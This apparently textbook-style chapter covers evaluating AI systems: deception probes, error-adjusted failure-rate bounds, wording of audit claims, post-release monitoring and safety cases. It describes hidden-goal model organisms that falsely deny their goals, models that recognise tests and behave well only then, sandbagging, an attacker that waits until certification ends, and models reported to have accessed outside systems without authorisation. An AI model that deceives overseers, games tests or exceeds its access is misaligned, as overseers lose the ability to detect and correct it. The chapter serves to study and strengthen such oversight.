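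A model trained to say something false may not be lying when it says it. If it was trained to claim that the sky is green, it might have come to represent this as true, or it might have learned the words as a reflex. If a lie detector then does not flag the claim, the error may be in labelling the claim a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it claims is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets can include only lies that some method can already detect.

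Small errors in setting a probe's threshold can greatly change its results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

A probe is also specific to one version of one model, because retraining can change what a direction in the activations represents. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes reusable. They described each input by how closely its activations resembled those for a fixed set of examples, and trained the probe on these similarities. On average, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. But on a set of questions about common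 misconceptions, the AUROC for predicting the correct answer fell from 89.1% to 72.5%. Some transfers failed even though a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the same property, so a developer who reuses a probe after an update has to test it again.

An evaluator can estimate a probe's sensitivity more realistically by planting several kinds of flaw with different training methods, setting the probe's threshold on all but one kind, and testing it on the kind left out. If the probe catches 99% of the flaws of familiar kinds but 40% of the unfamiliar kind, 40% is the better estimate of its sensitivity to natural failures, though these may differ even more from the flaws used to set the threshold.

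### From a flag to a finding

Even a probe that works as well on natural failures as on planted ones will raise mostly false alarms if the failures are rare. For example, if a probe catches 99% of failures and flags one harmless use in 1,000, then over a billion uses with a failure rate of one in a million, it will catch about 990 failures and raise about a million false alarms.

| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
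|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless uses | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

As with an imperfect judge of outputs, only about one flag in 1,000 is a real failure, so the developer couldn't shut down an account or withdraw a model based on a single flag. But the flags make real failures much easier to find. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 flagged uses, compared with about three million random ones.

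A second automated check can reduce the number further. If a language model reviewed every flagged use, caught 90% of the real failures and wrongly flagged one harmless use in 1,000, about 891 real failures and 1,000 false alarms would remain, few enough for people to review them all. But as with two judges, the probe and the language model may tend to err on the same uses. If the language model wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless uses that the probe had flagged, 100,000 false alarms would remain.

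Follow-up is most useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence from the one that raised the flag. If the flag concerns an action, the evaluator can check the records of what the assistant did and rerun the request many times. If it concerns an internal fault, the evaluator can design an input on which the fault would affect the output. For example, if an assistant seems to choose which files to delete by age, the evaluator could give it a folder in which the user has approved only the newest files for deletion. If the assistant then tries to delete the old ones, anyone can verify the failure.

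If the probe doesn't flag a use, the probability that the use is a failure falls from one in a million to one in 100 million, based on the figures in the table. But if there is an even chance that natural failures look nothing like the planted ones, so that the probe flags them no more often than harmless uses, the probability falls only to about one in two million.

A probe can also detect only the processing that a particular input triggers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model organism to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to treat free users normally. When the instructions identified the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal and 2% of its honest ones. When the instructions put the user on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the same false denials, which is no better than chance.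 Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when dealing with free users. To find the goal with this probe, an evaluator would have had to include business customers in the tests, because adding more conversations with free users would not have helped.

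## Wording the claim and checking it after release

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe detected a model's false denials to business customers but missed the same denials to free users. A report that "the probe found nothing" would therefore mean little unless it stated which users' conversations the probe was run on. Test counts, failed searches and estimates also need a description of the cases they cover.

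### The parts of a complete claim

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, recommend that evaluators write down before a test which conclusions each result will and won't allow. They tried this on a simulated system with 24 components and three levels of demand, and checked how often their method would report a fault in a healthy component. They ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes but counted components, because episodes aren't independent trials for this purpose. The method reported no fault in any of 20 healthy components, so they published a false-alarm rate of at most 13.9%, with 95% confidence. They had too little data for 17 of the 72 combinations of component and demand level, and recorded these as abstentions instead of passes.

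The table shows the parts of a complete claim for an audit of the office assistant. The audit and its numbers are invented.

| Part of the claim | In the assistant's audit |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Deleting or overwriting a user's files without permission |
| Judge and its error | A program compares the files before and after each task, and a language model checks for permission. Together they caught 57 of 60 planted failures. |
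| Input distribution | Tasks that English-speaking customers requested in September |
| Sampling rule | A random draw of at most one task per customer, run once each, with the number fixed in advance and no run discarded |
| Independent trials | 3,000, with no failure |
| Bound and confidence | At most one failure in 700 tasks, with 95% confidence |
| Access | Outputs, activations and a less safe variant of the model |
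| When the claim lapses | When the weights, instructions, tools or customers change |

The limit of one task per customer helps keep the trials independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same zero-failure formula to audit software that detects AI-written text, and warns that the formula can be invalid when texts share an author or come from related prompts.

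With a perfect judge, 3,000 clean trials would support an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. To allow for the judge's errors, the evaluator splits the 5% chance of being wrong equally between two bounds. The rate of failures that the judge detects is at most one in 814, and the judge's sensitivity is at least 86%, given that it detected 57 of 60 failures. Dividing one in 814 by 86% gives an upper bound of one in 700 on the rate of all failures.

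### One audit, worded three ways

The evaluator also searched for failures in 96 independent attempts and found none. The same search had previously found 16 of 20 planted flaws, each of which caused an unauthorised deletion about once in 1,000 ordinary tasks, and had raised a false alarm on one of 20 acceptable models. By Kaur's formula, finding none multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. At the cautious ends of the 95% intervals for the detection and false-alarm rates, the factor is only 1.8.

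A search that finds no failures may also have missed some that are hard to find. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) calculates that if each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a particular route to success, 96 attempts will find it 62% of the time. The evaluator's search would therefore have a 38% chance of missing a way to cause deletions that was equally hard to find.

Importance sampling on 200 requests to tidy shared folders estimated a failure rate of two in a million. All the failures were delete commands, because the less safe variant used as the proposal distribution never overwrote files.

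Finally, a probe read the activations during the 3,000 tasks and raised no flags. In earlier tests, it had caught 40% of failures from a kind of planted flaw that the evaluator hadn't used to set the threshold. The evaluator had set the threshold to flag one ordinary input in 1,000, so the probe should have raised about three false alarms. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms is 5%, which suggests that the threshold may be too high for this kind of task.

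The strongest claim that this evidence supports is long:

> Version 1 of the assistant, with its September instructions and tools, deletes or overwrites users' files without permission in at most one task in 700 (95% confidence, allowing for errors by the judge). This applies to tasks like those English-speaking customers requested in September. A search that had found 16 of 20 planted flaws found no failure. On 200 requests to tidy shared folders, the estimated rate of unauthorised delete commands, not counting overwritten files, was two in a million. A probe raised no flags, but its sensitivity is uncertain. The claim no longer applies if the weights, instructions, tools or customers change.

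A company might prefer to write that "the assistant deletes files without permission about twice in a million tasks". That figure is about 700 times lower than the bound, but it covers only one kind of failure on 200 chosen requests.

Importance sampling in the audit produced answers with unauthorised delete commands and showed that the original model gives them with a small but nonzero probability. These results contradict another tempting wording of the claim, that "testing, red teaming and internal inspection all confirm that the assistant never deletes files without permission".

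### Why the results can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that the assistant has a flaw like the planted ones. A model with such a flaw would pass all 3,000 tasks about 6% of the time, so a perfect score multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by about 17. Multiplying by 4.75 for the search that found no flaw gives odds of 82 to one in the model's favour, or a 1.2% probability of a flaw.

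This calculation assumes that a flawed model's chance of escaping the search is the same whether or not it has passed the tasks. But suppose one flawed model in five recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. At least 20% of flawed models would then pass both the tasks and the search, so the two results together could multiply the odds against a flaw by at most five. The probability of a flaw would be at least 17%.

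Methods can also fail together because they share a judge or a set of prompts. If the judge can't recognise overwritten files, it will miss them in both the random tasks and the search. The probe covered the same 3,000 tasks as the judge, so if none of them involved a Windows junction, neither result is evidence about junctions.

The evaluator can measure some of this overlap by running every method on the same planted flaws. If the tasks and the search both miss three of 20 flawed models, the estimated chance that both miss a flawed model is 15%, and the combined evidence multiplies the odds by at most 6.7. The separate figures imply a chance of about 1.2%. However, this comparison can't reveal a shared weakness that none of the planted flaws triggers.

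### How developers report that they found nothing

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for results of zero or nearly zero published by eight developers between January 2025 and August 2026. Singh audited the earliest suitable claim from each developer, preferring claims that included a count.

| Developer and model | Reported result | What the count covers |
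|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Tasks, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% self-harm defect rate | No denominator in the claim |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Within the safety threshold | No denominator in the claim |
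| xAI, Grok 4 | Below professional capability | No denominator in the claim |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No plausible catastrophic risk enabled | No denominator in the claim |
| Mistral AI | No suitable document found | – |

The three counts come from tests of dangerous capabilities, in which a zero means that the model couldn't do something. Anthropic's four tasks were reverse-engineering challenges. Treating the 120 attempts as independent trials gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the success rate. But a claim about other tasks of this kind rests on only four trials, which support an upper bound of 53% on the share of such tasks that the model could solve within 30 attempts. OpenAI's ten attempts support an upper bound of 26% on the success rate for one task and provide little evidence about any other.

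Microsoft's 0% could also be rounded. The audit doesn't show how common these problems are, because Singh chose one claim per developer and the missing denominators may appear elsewhere in the same documents.

Recent documents often report a search or a judgement instead of a rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains the sentence "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This wording is careful because it doesn't claim that no such jailbreak exists. To judge how reassuring it is, a reader would need to know how often the same search finds a critical jailbreak in a model that has one.

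Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic revised the rating after models accessed outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity evaluations, which is a good example of a developer weakening a claim in response to new evidence. But nobody can compare "very low" with a count of incidents unless the developer gives a number for it.

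The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a passage with a clearer sampling rule. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. The transcripts came from both the final model and partially trained versions. If the grader had found no cases, the sample would have supported an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of underperformance across this mixture, before allowing for the grader's errors. The bound for the final model alone would have been weaker.

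Failure counts need denominators too. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI found 27 task summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions. That would be 2.7% of 1,000 summaries but 0.0027% of a million.

### An attacker who waits for approval

A complete claim with a valid bound can still fail after release if someone waits for the tests to end before acting. Santos-Grueiro shows that no test can distinguish two policies that differ only in situations the test never reaches. Singh calculates how much harm such a difference allows when it begins at the moment of approval.

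The attacker in this calculation can interfere with the system, for example by altering what a tool returns, and the model itself need not be deceptive. The attacker does nothing until the evaluator certifies the system and then attacks every use. Suppose the certificate permits H further uses without inspection. Let v be the failure rate under attack, p the rate without it, and 1 − γ the minimum probability that the evaluator certifies an unattacked system. The expected number of additional failures is then at least

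H · (v − p) · (1 − γ).

If the evaluator certifies unattacked systems at least 95% of the time, the certificate covers 10,000 uses, and the attack raises the failure rate from zero to 50%, the attacker can cause at least 4,750 failures on average. Before certification, the attacked system produces the same observations as an unattacked one, so the evaluator certifies both equally often. After certification, the attack adds v − p expected failures per use, where p is the failure rate without the attack and v is the rate with it. The same bound holds for a longer or stricter test if it still certifies unattacked systems at least 95% of the time.

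The certificate's statistical guarantee still holds, because it covers only the failure rate during the assessment. The theorem also assumes that the inactive attacker leaves no trace in any observation, knows when certification happens, and keeps access afterwards. The evaluator is assumed to stop inspecting and to be unable to withdraw the certificate. The same mathematics would apply if the model itself were the adversary, provided it could recognise the end of testing and had behaved exactly like a safe model until then.

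Singh tested such attacks on simulated banking agents. All 48 test histories led to certification. In the tasks that followed, agents under attack violated a security goal in 96 of 192 cases, while agents not under attack did so in none of 191. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and had to infer whether certification had happened from messages that were right 80% of the time. On average, it estimated the probability that testing was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the messages were random. When Singh counted missing outcomes in the least favourable way, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Singh also gave the model the attacker's goal, so the experiment doesn't show that models adopt such a goal on their own.

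### Monitoring as continued sampling

A developer can remove one of the theorem's assumptions by counting failures after release and stopping the assistant if there are too many. The usual method keeps a running likelihood ratio. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is one in 1,000 and the monitor compares it with one in 100. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and each use without a failure multiplies it by 0.991. If the monitor stops the assistant when the ratio reaches 100, an assistant with an acceptable failure rate has at most a 1% chance of being stopped by mistake, however long it runs.

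A monitor with a single alternative rate can miss smaller increases. A steady failure rate of one in 500, twice the acceptable rate, would have less than a 10% chance of ever triggering this monitor. Singh therefore averages the ratio over many alternative rates. The number of failures beyond what the acceptable rate allows then grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of uses, even if the attacker can see the ratio.

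In 48 simulated deployments under attack, each with 24 tasks, this monitor reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81. It stopped 45 of these deployments and none of the 48 without an attack. Much of the reduction came from running only about half as many tasks. Among the tasks that ran, the violation rate fell from 50% to 31%. A monitor of this kind also acts only after failures have happened, which is too late to save a file that has no backup.

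Use after release without a detected failure also tightens the original bound. Suppose version 1 of the assistant completes 300,000 tasks after release and monitoring detects no unauthorised deletion. If the monitor detects every deletion, the bound is one in 100,000. If it detects half of them, the bound is one in 50,000. If the developer relies on complaints and only 5% of affected users complain, the bound is one in 5,000. One confirmed deletion would raise the bound for the monitor that detects half of deletions to about one in 32,000. These figures assume that the developer knows the monitor's sensitivity and chose in advance when to calculate the bound.

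Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to establish the sensitivity of real monitoring. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This second search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

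Finding four out of four known incidents is modest evidence of sensitivity. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, the result would show only that the scan detects at least 47% of incidents, with 95% confidence. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to detect. The size of the scan doesn't solve this problem, because Claude's review covered only what the first stage had flagged.

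OpenAI's monitoring also has two stages. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. The company also tests how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If that reliability fell, the bound would loosen even if the monitors still detected no failures.

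### When the count starts again

A count of clean uses applies to one version of the model, with particular tools and users. The count therefore restarts when the model is retrained, though the old count can still inform the prior for the new version.

Developers usually describe a model's tools in its instructions, so adding a tool changes the input for every task, including those that don't use it. An evaluator who wants to keep the old count for those tasks has to show that the change makes no difference to them, for example by running a sample of them with both the old and new instructions.

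Tasks from a new group of users need to be counted separately. Suppose the 95% upper bound on the assistant's failure rate is one in 50,000 when a new group arrives and makes up 10% of all use. With no information about the new group, the overall failure rate could be just over 10%. After 30,000 clean tasks from that group, with a monitor that detects half of all failures, the group's 95% bound is about one in 5,000 and the overall bound is about one in 26,000. Confidence in the overall bound is only 90%, because either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong.

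Zhu and Chang show how a change in use can look like a fault. They set a detector using data from the middle of three demand levels, then tested it at all three using only healthy data. It raised an alarm in none of the 15 checks at the middle level, but in all 15 at another level and 14 of 15 at the third. They recommend treating such an alarm as a reason to collect new reference data, not as evidence of a failure.

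Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. A new group of customers could invalidate a failure-rate bound without meeting either condition.

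### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal version to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims until each has direct evidence. For the office assistant, the main claim might be that it won't cause serious data loss at a certain company. The supporting claims might be that unauthorised deletions are rare, that a program outside the model blocks most of them, and that backups can restore the rest.

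In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The accompanying guidelines, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking a training run, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its process.

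Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. One of its main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing. The report supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training processes, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

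The main objection to such arguments is that dividing them into separate claims can hide an assumption the claims share. If Claude models recognise tests and behave well in them, the good record of earlier models and the assessment of the current ones both become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. But the four supporting claims together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them only to the extent that they could fail separately.

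The same problem affects layers of protection. OpenAI relies on several so that the others can help if one fails. If three layers each missed 10% of dangerous actions and their errors were independent, all three would miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. But if all three depended on the model's written reasoning, and the model left its intentions out of that reasoning in 5% of dangerous cases, all three would miss at least 5%.

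Vague terms can also make an argument seem stronger than its evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an example safety case that includes Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities. The paper finds that the case doesn't adequately define "stealth" or "basic situational awareness", and cites an analysis that found the test tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims about these abilities.

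Outside reviewers can look for shared assumptions, but their access limits what they can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A review with this level of access can test the reasoning in a safety case but can't independently check the experiments behind it.

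For each assumption, a developer can list the evidence that would lose its value if the assumption were false, which shows where several pieces of evidence share an assumption. If the office assistant recognised when it was being tested, the clean tasks and the failed search would be much weaker evidence. So would the importance-sampling estimate, because the model might assign different probabilities to the same actions in real use. The backups and the external program that blocks deletions would still work, provided the assistant couldn't disable them. The case for release would then depend mainly on how many harmful deletions the program lets through and how reliably the company can restore the files.
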